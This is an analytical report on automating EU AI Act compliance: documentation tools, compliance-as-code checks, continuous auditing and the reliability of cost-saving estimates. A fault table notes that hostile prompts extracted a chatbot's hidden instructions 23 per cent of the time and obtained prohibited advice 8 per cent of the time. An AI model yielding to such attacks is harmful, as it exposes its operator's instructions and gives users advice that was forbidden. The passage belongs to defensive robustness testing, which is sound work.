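Weave, which makes AutoIND, funded the study jointly with Takeda, and the authors include Weave employees and shareholders. Before the test, a regulatory writer and an AI engineer adjusted the tool's prompts using five reports from each application. The reported drafting hours exclude this preparation, which a new customer might also need. A supplier's involvement gives it a say in which documents to test, when to start and stop the clock, and what counts as a serious error, though it doesn't make the measured times wrong.

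How the researchers treated errors is a good reason for caution. They decided in advance that omitting a mandatory analysis of the dose formulation would be a critical error. They then reported no critical errors, although the drafts omitted that analysis every time it was required. Only one assessor scored the drafts.

The study is good evidence that software can condense thousands of pages into a rough draft within hours. It is weaker evidence about a lender, whose Annex IV file may be closer in length to the 21 pages in Sovrano and colleagues' credit example. The lender has far less source material to condense, and much of its work is making decisions that aren't in any source document.

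### How a file goes out of date

If the lender retrains its model in March and replaces candidate 31 with candidate 44, the registry changes at once, but the documentation still lists candidate 31's accuracy. A tool connected to the registry can update the documentation's model version, metrics, data statistics and list of changes whenever a new model goes live.

The written passages are harder to update. Someone may have written that the model is less accurate for low earners, which was true of candidate 31 but may not be true of candidate 44. The tool could link that paragraph to the test results it relies on and flag it when those results change. This is safer than regenerating the whole file, which could overwrite a lawyer's corrections and bring back old mistakes.

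A file can also become outdated while the model stays the same. For systems that search a collection of documents, *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes that the software store a hash of the collection and trigger a new risk assessment whenever the documents change. At the lender, rewriting the manual's passage on seasonal income would trigger a new assessment of the assistant. The rule ensures that someone looks at the change, but that person still has to assess the risk.

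Old versions of the documentation need to stay available too. Lucaj and colleagues recommend treating each version as an unchangeable snapshot. If an applicant complains in June about a rejection in February, the lender needs the file for candidate 31, not the current one.

Automatic updating cannot capture a change that leaves no record. If loan officers start using the score to set credit limits, the intended purpose in the file no longer matches the system's use, but no version number changes. Punzi and colleagues include the frequency of reviews among their questions for providers. A useful review at the lender would include asking loan officers how they use the score.

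## Running compliance checks automatically

The hash check on the lender's manual is an example of a compliance check as code, a rule written as a program that tests a system automatically and stores the result as evidence. Such checks ensure that a test runs every time, and one small study suggests they can remove most of the labour of an audit. But people still have to decide what to test and what result is good enough, and a system that breaks the law can still pass a badly chosen test.

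### From a legal duty to a program

Article 9's duty to manage risks continuously is too general for a program to test. Developers therefore choose a condition that a program can measure, set a threshold, decide when the test runs, and store the result under the relevant article.

| Step | The lender's check on its manual |
|---|---|
| Legal duty | Article 9, continuous risk management |
| Measurable condition | The manual has the same hash as at the last risk assessment |
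| Threshold | No difference |
| Time of the test | Before each release and every night |
| Consequence of failure | The assistant keeps using the old manual |
| Stored record | Result, both hashes, time, version of the rule, "Article 9" |

Suppose the credit team rewrites the passage on seasonal income. The hash changes, the check fails that night, and the software tests the assistant on 500 questions with the new manual. The assistant gets 36 wrong, up from 16. A credit expert reads the new mistakes, finds that the new wording is ambiguous, corrects it and signs a new risk assessment. The program then stores the new hash, and the check passes.

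Paul and Nandy's *Governance-as-Code* describes a case with similar numbers, in which an advisory chatbot's error rate rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent after its owner rebuilt the document collection three times without reassessing the risks. The Act requires a new conformity assessment, the formal procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements, only after a "substantial modification". It's unclear whether new documents count as one when the model stays the same.

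The hash doesn't resolve that question either, because it changes whether someone corrects a comma or reverses a lending rule. Punzi and colleagues suggest that providers define in advance how they will distinguish relevant changes from minor ones, then decide which relevant changes are substantial modifications. At the lender, a person has to make both judgements. The 500 questions help only if some of them concern the passage that changed.

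Blocking the new version also has a downside when the rewrite corrects a mistake, because the assistant will go on giving the wrong answer until the expert has time to look. For some checks, it's better to send a warning and let the release go ahead.

### Five checks on a credit model

In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) applied an automated compliance-checking tool to a public dataset of 1,000 German loan customers. A compliance officer writes the conditions and thresholds in a policy file, and the software checks the data before training and the model afterwards. The file also specifies whether failing each check blocks the process, triggers a warning or is only logged.

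| Check | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the smaller class relative to the larger | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Ratio between men and women in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio between age groups in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Model's accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gap between men and women in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

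The failed check was useful because the software recorded the age disparity as an open risk and created a task to address it. The researchers had adjusted the training data only for gender, so the age disparity remained.

Two of the passes are less reassuring. The class sizes imply that 700 of the 1,000 customers were good risks, so a program that approved everyone would be about 70 per cent accurate and could meet the accuracy threshold. The gender check uses the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which one group's success rate should be at least 80 per cent of another's. The paper gives this ratio as 0.818 in its results but as 0.787, which would fail, in its breakdown by group, and it doesn't explain the difference. The breakdown also appears to compare the shares of bad risks. Comparing the shares of good risks gives about 0.90. An auditor therefore needs to see how the software calculated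 a ratio, as well as the stored "pass".

The researchers ran the same software on a medical imaging system, which suggests that the design isn't limited to credit models. They did not measure labour in either case. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software.

### Declaring a threshold for robustness

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, roughly the ability to keep working properly when inputs are faulty or hostile, but gives no number. Paul and Nandy propose that the provider calculate one:

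threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)

The floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or official standard. The baseline is the robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerated loss is how far performance may fall below that claim. Suppose the lender tests its assistant with 200 hostile prompts and measures the share the assistant resists.

| Floor | Baseline | Tolerated loss | Threshold |
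|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

In the first row, an assistant that resists 94 per cent of the prompts passes and one that resists 92 per cent fails. In the second row, the baseline minus the loss is only 0.89, so the floor applies and both assistants pass.

The formula's main advantage is that the software stores all three inputs with their sources, so an auditor can dispute them. Its weakness, shown in the second row, is that the lender can give itself an easier test by claiming less in its documentation. The software also checks that the threshold is not below the floor, but the formula can never produce one that is, so this check only catches thresholds entered by hand.

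Chance also affects whether an assistant passes a test. An assistant that resists 92 per cent of hostile prompts in the long run should fail a 93 per cent threshold, but it will pass a 200-prompt test about 36 per cent of the time. If the engineers may repeat a failed test with new prompts, the assistant's chance of passing at least once in three attempts rises to 74 per cent. The lender should therefore store every run, including the failures.

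### The *Governance-as-Code* study

Paul and Nandy wrote 43 checks for systems built on language models. Nine cover robustness, eight cover risk management, five cover the content of outputs, and seven each cover the origin of data, human oversight, and logging. Some run before deployment, some determine whether a release may go ahead, and others run while the system is in use.

The checks were tested on two company systems. One was a chatbot for regulated advice, which searched 84,000 documents and answered 12,000 questions a day. The other wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day. For comparison, a team of lawyers and engineers reviewed both systems by hand and found eight faults in the chatbot and four in the text generator. The software also found all twelve.

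| System | Article | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 9 | Staff rebuilt the document collection without reassessing risks |
| Chatbot | 10 | Logs omitted the temperature for each request |
| Chatbot | 14 | Staff reviewed only 50 of 12,000 daily answers |
| Chatbot | 15 | Nobody had tested hostile prompts; 23 per cent of attacks extracted the hidden instructions and 8 per cent obtained prohibited advice |
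| Chatbot | 11 and 53 | A third of 42,000 training examples had no recorded source |
| Chatbot | 10 | Nobody had tested for bias; answers varied with customers' implied demographics |
| Chatbot | 9 | The list of 14 risks left out an ability the model gained in later training |
| Chatbot | 9 | Three changes to the standing instructions led to no compliance review |
| Generator | 50 | Texts had no machine-readable mark identifying them as AI output |
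| Generator | 10 | Descriptions of beauty products varied with demographics |
| Generator | 11 | Nobody had recorded which customer groups dominated the training texts |
| Generator | 15 | The safety filter let through 34 per cent of subtly misleading claims |

The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. With the software, the same work took 18 hours, or 75 per cent less. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the software had flagged, and collecting the evidence and everything else took the other four. Eliminating those four hours would have raised the saving only to 81 per cent, so any large further saving would have to come from reviewing failures faster.

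The result is plausible because many of the faults are missing records or tests, which software can find quickly. For example, a program can detect that a log has no temperature field without interpreting the law. The full set of checks adds only about 45 minutes to each release.

### How far to trust the 75 per cent

The saving comes from a single audit of the chatbot. Paul and Nandy give no hours for the text generator, so it is unclear whether the percentage would be similar for a different system. They also designed the software and ran the comparison themselves. They don't report whether they had finalised the 43 checks before seeing the auditors' findings. If they hadn't, they could have written checks for faults they already knew about, even unintentionally.

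Using the manual audit as the yardstick also hides any fault that both the auditors and the software missed. The software found exactly the same faults as the auditors, which is a little surprising for a tool that can send hundreds of test prompts. Perhaps there was nothing more to find, or perhaps the researchers did not count additional alerts as findings. Twelve faults are too few to establish a high detection rate. If faults are independent, a tool that catches 80 per cent of them would still catch all twelve about 7 per cent of the time.

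The study doesn't report the number of false alarms. The 14 hours of review should include any time spent on them, so the omission doesn't necessarily distort the labour figure. But a buyer can't predict how many hours of review its own system would need. For instance, the same software might flag thirty matters instead of eight under the lender's stricter fairness rules.

The study also omits the hours spent writing the checks, connecting them to the two systems and keeping them up to date, so it cannot show how many audits it takes to recover the time spent building them. The lender could reuse some of the work for later audits, but every new model or change in the law would require some rewriting.

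Paul and Nandy classify the text generator as a limited-risk system, but Articles 10, 11 and 15 apply only to high-risk ones. Three of its four faults therefore do not breach the Act, though they may be worth fixing. A tool that reports them as compliance failures could create work that the law doesn't require. Paul and Nandy also say that three of the twelve findings trigger penalties, assuming that the high-risk duties would apply from August 2026. Two of the three concern Articles 9 and 14, which now apply to such a chatbot only from December 2027.

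Stronger evidence on automatic checks is hard to find. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of practical controls for AI systems, including rules that block a release. Many of these studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer evaluate them in realistic production settings or over long periods. The two reviewers' initial agreement on which full papers to include was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.28), so a different pair might have chosen other studies. But the shortage of tests in production matches what Naveed and colleagues found for monitoring.

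### Whether 50 reviewed answers a day are too few

Staff reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4 per cent. The software flagged this sample as far too small to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence. Paul and Nandy don't give the required number, which depends heavily on what "detect" means.

It could mean seeing at least one bad answer on a day when 5 per cent are bad. The chance of missing them all in *n* answers is 0.95ⁿ, so staff need

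1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives *n* = 59

With 50 answers, the chance of seeing a bad one is 92 per cent. On this reading, the team is nine answers short and the finding is greatly overstated.

"Detect" could also mean estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points:

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385

Fifty answers a day is far too few, although the team could combine eight days of answers to get 400 if quality stayed the same. The formula assumes the worst case, in which half of all answers are bad. If the share of bad answers is near 5 per cent, about 73 answers are enough.

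On either interpretation, the 0.4 per cent hardly matters, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many answers staff read. Reading 59 answers would work about as well for a chatbot that gave 1.2 million answers a day.

The finding may still be right, but because customers received every answer before anyone had reviewed it, so staff could not stop a bad one. Whether Article 14 allows that for regulated advice is a legal question, and changing the sample size would not settle it.

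### Duties without a pass mark

Paul and Nandy leave out quality management, registration and the conformity assessment procedure because these concern how an organisation works. They also take the system's risk classification as given, since it is a legal judgement. A wrong classification can make all the checks useless. If the lender wrongly decides that its assistant is not part of a high-risk system, nobody will run the high-risk checks, and the dashboard will show no failures.

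Online tools offer to help with classification. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them, most of which are questionnaires. The researchers ran six invented scenarios through eight of the tools, producing 48 reports. The reports usually included a risk assessment, but they often failed to establish whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which determines most of the duties. Advice on next steps often just repeated the law. The researchers consider the tools useful only for early orientation and warn of a "false sense of compliance". The questionnaires also depend on what the user enters, so a lender that ticks "yes" for risk management gets credit for it even if nobody has assessed a risk.

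Even after the lender has classified its system correctly, it still has to interpret contested legal terms such as "appropriate". Harmonised standards are official technical standards that give a provider a presumption of conformity if it follows them, and they might eventually supply thresholds for such terms. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 European standards bodies were still developing them and had missed their original 2025 target. Until the standards are available, a robustness threshold of 0.93 is the lender's own interpretation, and an authority or a court may disagree.

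A reasonable test for bias can produce a misleading pass. Paul and Nandy send the chatbot the same request many times and change only the customer's implied age, income, region or gender. The software then compares eight features of the answers, such as how cautious they are and how strongly they recommend something. The system passes if none of the differences is statistically significant.

Suppose the lender's assistant discourages 30 per cent of younger applicants and 40 per cent of older ones from applying. With 50 test requests for each group, a single significance test at the usual 5 per cent level would miss this difference 82 per cent of the time. With 500 for each group, it would miss it only 9 per cent of the time. The lender can therefore make a biased assistant more likely to pass by testing it with fewer requests. A better rule would fix the number of requests in advance and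 set a limit on the size of the difference.

Software that wrongly finds a system compliant usually does more harm than software that wrongly finds one noncompliant. Marino and Lane (2026) explain in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that after a wrong pass, nobody makes the necessary repairs, and penalties or harm may follow. A wrong failure leads to unnecessary work, which is a smaller problem. Marino and Lane propose measuring both kinds of error on a benchmark dataset.

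### Continuous auditing under ETSI TS 104 008

The most detailed official procedure for such checks is *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), from ETSI, one of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises. The specification sets out how to derive a test from a law and keep running it. An organisation first lists the requirements that apply to its system. For each one, it names a quality, such as accuracy or privacy, and the risks to that quality, then defines a measurable requirement, a metric and a method of measurement. It must justify each threshold by the system's intended use, state how often the test runs, and document uncertainty in the measurements.

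Tests run whenever the organisation deploys a new model and at fixed intervals afterwards. Events such as drift or a security problem can also trigger them. The software compares the results with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The organisation can assess itself or give an outside auditor access to the results.

ETSI makes clear that the Act doesn't require this method. Paul and Nandy point out that TS 104 008 is not a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity.

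TS 104 008 includes two invented examples, and both show how much the result depends on the metric. In one, an assistant summarises customers' support tickets and must not reveal personal data in its answers or logs. The threshold nevertheless allows detected leaks in 0.5 per cent of outputs and log entries, and the system passes with 0.3 per cent. At 12,000 answers a day, an officially "conformant" system would leak personal data about 36 times a day. The metric also counts only the leaks that the scanner finds, so a worse scanner makes it easier to pass. If the scanner misses half of them, the true rate is 0.6 per cent and the system should have failed.

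The other example monitors a sales forecasting model using the population stability index, with a limit of 0.20. The index reaches 0.27, so the system becomes temporarily non-conformant and its owner plans to retrain the model. Under the same rule, the lender's harmless advertising campaign would make its credit model non-conformant, while the damaging rise in interest rates would not.

The procedure also needs a lot of human work. Before the first test, the organisation must know which laws apply, classify the system's risk, and name someone with the authority to accept risks. Stakeholders then approve the test plan and regularly review the reports. Knogin, which sells software for TS 104 008, promises proof of system quality "without manual effort". That could be true of collecting the measurements, but not of the whole procedure as ETSI wrote it.

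At least one trial has been reported. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) applied the method to a system that answers questions about medical images. They used only part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices, so the trial was not a complete assessment even under that one set of guidelines. The paper's abstract describes a proof of concept and gives no error rates or hours saved.

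The trial was not independent either. Knoblauch works at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS and had proposed an early version of the method with a colleague, Großmann, who now chairs ETSI's working group on AI testing. In *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, the institute says it played a key role in writing the specification. A more convincing trial would plant undisclosed faults in a live system, have both an outside audit team and the software check it, and record how long each takes and what mistakes each makes.

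## How much compliance labour the tools can remove

MLOps tools could plausibly remove between a fifth and a half of the hours a provider's own staff spend complying with the AI Act. This range comes from forecasts and one small audit, because no provider has yet had to meet the high-risk duties. It leaves out the work the tools create, which can cancel the whole saving at a firm with a single system.

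### Eight tasks and the part a program can do

| Task | Example at the lender | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Decide what "appropriate" robustness means for credit scoring | Find the relevant articles |
| Classification | Decide whether the loan officers' assistant is part of a high-risk system | Ask standard questions |
| Evidence gathering | Collect versions, test results and logs | Most of it, if the records exist |
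| Writing | Draft the technical documentation | Fill in numbers and draft descriptions |
| Testing | Measure accuracy, bias and robustness | Run the tests, but not decide which ones matter |
| Review | Judge failures and accept the remaining risks | Sort and summarise the failures |
| External assessment | Answer an outside assessor, where the law requires one | Supply records quickly |
| Upkeep | Repeat the work after a new model or a change in the law | Rerun tests and flag outdated passages |

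*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) divides the cost of compliance into understanding the Act, which may take legal expertise, and building the required measures into a system. Tools help mostly with the building.

Even evidence gathering is hard to automate when someone else holds the evidence. Some companies interviewed for the 2025 paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describe trouble getting compliance information, particularly when they work with open-source models. The lender's experiment tracker can't supply the training history of a model the lender didn't train. Marino and Lane expect automation to make compliance cheaper, but they also warn that assembling all the information such software needs about a system is a large job in itself.

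### Where the 17 per cent comes from

The most widely quoted estimate is that compliance adds 17 per cent to the cost of an AI system. It comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues prepared for the European Commission while it was drafting the Act.

They split each planned requirement into small activities, such as checking data or holding a meeting, and rated each as easy, moderate or complex. They took a standard number of minutes for each activity from a table the German government uses for such estimates, then multiplied the time by €32 an hour, the average labour cost in the EU's information and communication sector.

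| Requirement | Hours | Cost of those hours | Extra staff and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| Total (hours rounded) | 343 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

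The total annual cost for a firm that does none of this work already is 17 per cent of €170,000, their reference price for a custom-built AI system. They projected that by 2025 existing practice would cover more than a third of that cost, leaving €18,629, or 11 per cent of the reference price.

Renda and colleagues checked their assumptions with a questionnaire and workshops, but nobody timed the work itself. Most of the experts they consulted thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. At €64 an hour, the total cost would be about €53,000, or 31 per cent of the system's price, for the same hours of work. Hours are therefore a better basis than euros for judging what a tool saves.

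The 343 hours also leave out the extra staff in the table, a data officer and a data scientist who together spend a fifth of a full-time job on the system. At the same wage, that is another 400 hours, so the forecast implies about 743 hours a year. Documents and records, which logging tools help with most directly, take up only about a ninth of the itemised hours. The forecast also assumes that the firm spends €500 on monitoring software.

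Certification by an outside body would cost another €16,800 to €23,000. The upper figure includes 150 hours for preparing the technical file, the time an earlier study gave for documenting a laptop. Most of the rest pays the certifier's staff, at €300 to €400 an hour. If well-kept records saved them five hours, the provider could save up to €2,000, about the same as 62 hours of its own staff's time at €32 an hour. But our lender would not pay for certification, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess themselves.

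### The dispute over €400,000

Yew and colleagues, like Marino and Lane, also repeat a much larger estimate of up to €400,000. The costs above can't account for all of it, since the five requirements and the more expensive certification total about €52,000. The estimate most likely includes setting up a quality management system, the written procedures and responsibilities by which a firm controls its work.

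ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes an argument over whether estimates of the Act's costs should include a quality management system, which costs hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Ben Mueller included it in his critical study for the Center for Data Innovation. Commission staff left it out because most companies that make AI systems already have one, and said including it would be "misleading".

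Each side is right about some firms. A regulated lender can largely meet the Act's quality-management duty through the governance rules it already follows under financial services law. A ten-person startup selling its first product may have to write its procedures from scratch, and an MLOps tool would save it little of that work.

Industry estimates are higher still. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues for postponing the Act, puts the initial cost for a firm of 50 people at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. It focuses on firms that make products such as machines and medical devices, and describes their existing safety rules as the world's strictest. Many of these firms should therefore already have a quality management system, so the initial figure is probably too high for them.

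### The Commission's estimates for the Omnibus

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, its staff acknowledged that there were "no reliable calculations" of what compliance costs businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) still puts the theoretical maximum at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verifying some systems. The €10,000 figure is about a third of the €29,277 that Renda and colleagues estimated, which shows how much these estimates depend on the work a firm is assumed to do anyway.

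The staff also estimated that costs would rise by 34 per cent on average if companies had to comply without harmonised standards. They had surveyed companies that had pledged to prepare for the Act early, and received 44 replies. Of those who answered this question, 20 per cent expected an increase of at least 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. The other 40 per cent gave no figure. Taking 80 per cent for the top group and the midpoints for the other two gives

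0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34

The average appears to count companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, it would be 57 per cent. The unrounded percentages also imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question.

The estimate is weak, but it suggests that clear standards could save a provider as much labour as a good tool. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that missing standards and guidance have made the compliance burden heavier than expected. When standards and guidance are missing, staff spend more time interpreting the requirements, which is the task tools help with least.

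The European Commission forecasts a saving of €2,000 per system for somewhat larger firms that may now use the simplified documentation form. This is 25 per cent of about €8,000, the sum of the documentation and information costs in the 2021 study, so the newer figure applies an assumed percentage to the old forecast. The saving of up to €5 billion by 2029 in the Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) is also a forecast, and it comes from a whole package of changes to digital laws rather than from software.

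In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for systems already covered by product-safety and quality-management rules. Mills does not name the source document, and the range matches none of the official estimates above, so a firm should leave it out of its budget until the source is found.

### A limit on the saving

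Let *a* be the share of compliance labour that a tool can automate, and *r* the fraction of that share that people still have to do, for instance because they check the results. If running the tool takes *t*, also as a share of the original labour, the labour that remains is

1 − a + ar + t

In *Governance-as-Code*, the audit of the advice chatbot took 18 hours with software and 72 without, so *r* was 0.25 for that audit. If we leave out *t* for now, the remaining labour is as follows.

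| Share automated | Nothing left to do (*r* = 0) | A quarter left (*r* = 0.25) | Half left (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.3 | 70% | 77.5% | 85% |
| *a* = 0.7 | 30% | 47.5% | 65% |

With *r* at 0.25, the tool saves 22.5 per cent of the labour in the first row and 52.5 per cent in the second. Even a perfect tool can't save more than *a*. The 75 per cent saving on the chatbot's audit would apply to compliance as a whole only if compliance consisted entirely of audits.

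The 2021 forecast gives a rough idea of *a*. A tool that took over all the hours Renda and colleagues assigned to checking datasets, testing, keeping technical records and describing performance would remove 141 of the 343 itemised hours, or 41 per cent. If it also drafted the whole technical file, its share would rise to 291 of 493 hours, or 59 per cent. If the total also included the 400 hours of work by the data officer and the data scientist, and the tool did none of that work, its share would fall to 33 per cent.

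This sorting favours the tool, because the testing hours include brainstorming about threats and workshops with outside experts, so an *a* of 0.7 is optimistic. Much of the other work involves dealing with people or making judgements, such as 30 hours answering customers' questions and 25 considering how the system might harm people's safety or fundamental rights.

For a system that needs 743 hours a year, the tool would save 167 hours if *a* is 0.3 and 390 if it is 0.7. At €32 an hour, those savings are worth about €5,300 and €12,500. If running the tool takes another 5 per cent of the original labour, each saving falls by 37 hours.

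### When a tool repays the time spent building it

The chatbot audit saved 54 hours, but somebody had to write the checks first. The number of audits needed to recover that time is

building hours / (hours saved per audit − upkeep hours per audit)

Suppose the lender spends 400 hours writing checks and connecting them to its system. If the checks need no upkeep and save 54 hours per audit, it recovers that time at the eighth audit (400 / 54 = 7.4). That takes two years with quarterly audits and eight years with annual ones.

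Upkeep means the lender takes longer to break even. If engineers spend 20 hours between audits adjusting the checks, each audit saves only 34 hours net, and the lender breaks even at the twelfth audit, after three years. If it replaces the system after 18 months and can't reuse the checks, it won't break even, because it will have recovered at most 324 of the 400 hours.

A ready-made tool takes much less time at the start. The startup that installed Langfuse spent about 32 person-hours on it, less than the chatbot's owner saved on one audit. But a tracing tool only supplies records, so the startup would still have to write or buy the checks that use them.

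### Work and expenses that tools create

Storage is one of the smaller expenses. Standard Intelligence, in an undated guide to compliance costs, estimates that storing ten years of evidence from a system that generates 50 gigabytes a year costs about €2,400. It puts automated release checks at €2,000 to €10,000, and the computing for fairness and other tests at €3,000 to €15,000. These figures are assertions rather than records of actual spending, but the guide argues convincingly that the work of keeping old evidence retrievable, so that someone can still open a 2028 file in 2037, costs more than storing it.

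Licence fees can cancel the whole saving. If a tool costs €10,000 a year, it has to save 312 hours of labour at €32 an hour to cover its price. That is nearly twice the 167 hours the lender would save if *a* is 0.3.

Alerts can take even more time. Twenty a week, at 45 minutes each, come to 780 hours a year, which is more than the 2021 forecast for all five requirements together. Not all of this is compliance labour, since the lender would want to know about a corrupted income field even if the Act did not exist. But a monitor bought to save the compliance team work may create more work for the engineers than it saves.

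Detailed traces also create privacy work, such as deleting personal fields on time and finding an applicant's records when they ask for a copy. If this work takes two hours a week, it adds 104 hours a year and reduces the annual saving from 167 hours to 63.

Integration costs depend heavily on timing. In *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026), David Menninger of the research firm ISG says that for many enterprises "the biggest cost has been retrofitting governance into AI deployments". This is an analyst's opinion, not based on recorded hours, but the lender's loan form shows why it is plausible. Adding the trace identifier while developers are building the form takes one more field, whereas adding it two years later means changing the form, the database and every program that reads from it, then testing them all again.

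### One system or several hundred

A bank can spread the work of writing checks over many systems. Suppose 360 of the 400 building hours go into writing the checks and 40 into connecting them to one system, and each audit takes 54 fewer hours, as before.

| | One system | 200 similar systems | 200 systems of 50 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours writing checks | 360 | 360 | 18,000 |
| Hours connecting systems | 40 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
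| Hours saved per round of audits | 54 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Rounds needed to break even | 8 | 1 | 3 |

The bank with similar systems recovers its time in the first round. If it has 50 kinds of system, each needing its own checks, it needs three rounds, still far fewer than the firm with one system. The number of systems that can share a check matters more than the size of the workforce. A small firm can get part of this advantage by buying ready-made checks from a supplier that has spread the cost over its customers, if the firm's system resembles theirs.

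The Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring but excludes fraud detection, so many of a bank's models need no audit under the Act. The bank should leave these models out when it estimates its savings on AI Act compliance, though automating their audits may still be worthwhile for other reasons.

A tool saves a small firm less money if the firm already uses the simplified form. If documentation costs €8,000, a tool that halves the cost saves €4,000, but it saves only €3,000 if the form has already cut the cost to €6,000. A small firm with only one system might do better to use the form, install a free tracing tool for debugging, and run its compliance tests by hand once a year.

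### The missing time records

A firm's time sheets from before and after it bought a tool would be far better evidence than these forecasts. Banks and medical device makers are the obvious places to look, because their regulators have long required them to validate and document what they use or sell. A bank could compare the hours its staff spent validating each credit model in the year before it bought the tool and the year after. None of the figures above is based on such records from either industry, though some firms may hold the data privately.

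The official figures for medical devices are forecasts too. The European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025) estimates what manufacturers would save if the EU simplified its rules on medical devices, not what they have saved by using software. It also describes a problem that AI providers may come to recognise, which is that manufacturers have to write several overlapping documents about a device's performance after its sale, often with the same information in each. A tool can copy the information from one document to the next, but people still have to review every copy unless the rules stop requiring the duplicates.

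The lender could produce the missing evidence itself with little effort. Its staff would record the hours they spend on each of the eight tasks for two audits before installing a tool and at least four afterwards, including time spent on the tool. They should not switch to the simplified form until the last of these audits is finished.

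## Where suppliers' and analysts' figures come from

Without time records, buyers must rely on the savings figures that suppliers and analysts publish. Gartner forecasts a 20 per cent fall in compliance costs, IBM advertises that internal audit fees can be cut by half, and DuploCloud offers to automate 70 to 80 per cent of the technical controls. None of the three has published a comparison of the hours people spend on AI Act compliance with and without a tool.

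### How much testing 94 sources report

The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues is the best check on how much monitoring tools have been tested. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, and retrieved 7,186 items. Two of the researchers independently screened these and kept 60. They found another 34 by following citations to and from those 60. Of the final 94 sources, 37 are academic publications and 57 come from outside academic publishing, including 39 tool websites.

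Sixteen sources study how practitioners work and have no tool to evaluate. The table divides the other 78 by type of publication.

| Evidence | Academic publications | Other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Stored data or controlled setting | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

A third of the academic publications report a live evaluation, but only one of the 54 other sources does. Buyers are far more likely to read those other sources.

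The 42 unevaluated sources are mostly product websites, and a company that had run a good experiment might have published it elsewhere, so the count doesn't prove that the tools are untested. The researchers also left out pages whose terms of use restrict research or comparisons with competitors, so the count could not include some suppliers' products.

The review also gives a more detailed picture of which work the tools automate.

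| Stage | Largely automatic | People still involved |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | – | Choosing measures, writing data rules, setting thresholds |
| Collecting | Intercepting requests and responses | Adding instrumentation and traces |
| Detecting | Statistical tests, rules, language-model judges | – |
| Notifying | Sending alerts | Preparing reports, reading dashboards |
| Investigating | – | Reading traces, examining subgroups, finding causes |
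| Responding | Blocking outputs, some retraining | Other retraining |

A supplier can truthfully advertise "automated monitoring" even if its product automates only detection and people still have to trace each alert to its cause.

In their review, Naveed and colleagues sorted the measures used in evaluations into seven types, such as model accuracy, running speed, business impact and users' opinions. None of the types covers compliance labour, and they report no study that timed it. The closest figures come from Sentry, a supplier that reports a 10 to 15 per cent rise in productivity and 20 to 30 per cent faster incident resolution. These figures concern engineering work, and Naveed and colleagues cite them as claims without an evaluation.

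### Gartner's "3.4 times more likely"

The research firm Gartner sells advice to executives and technology suppliers. Its *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) reports a survey of 360 organisations about AI governance platforms, software that lists a firm's AI systems and tracks their risks and compliance. Organisations that had deployed one were "3.4 times more likely" to achieve high effectiveness in AI governance.

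An earlier press release, Gartner (2025), describes what appears to be the same survey. Respondents answered in May and June 2025 and worked for organisations with at least 250 full-time employees. Gartner left out IT software companies, so the survey probably missed many of the firms that the AI Act would treat as providers.

It's hard to tell how large the difference was, because a ratio of 3.4 could mean 68 per cent against 20, or 17 per cent against 5. If Gartner compared odds instead of probabilities, 3.4 would mean only 46 per cent against 20.

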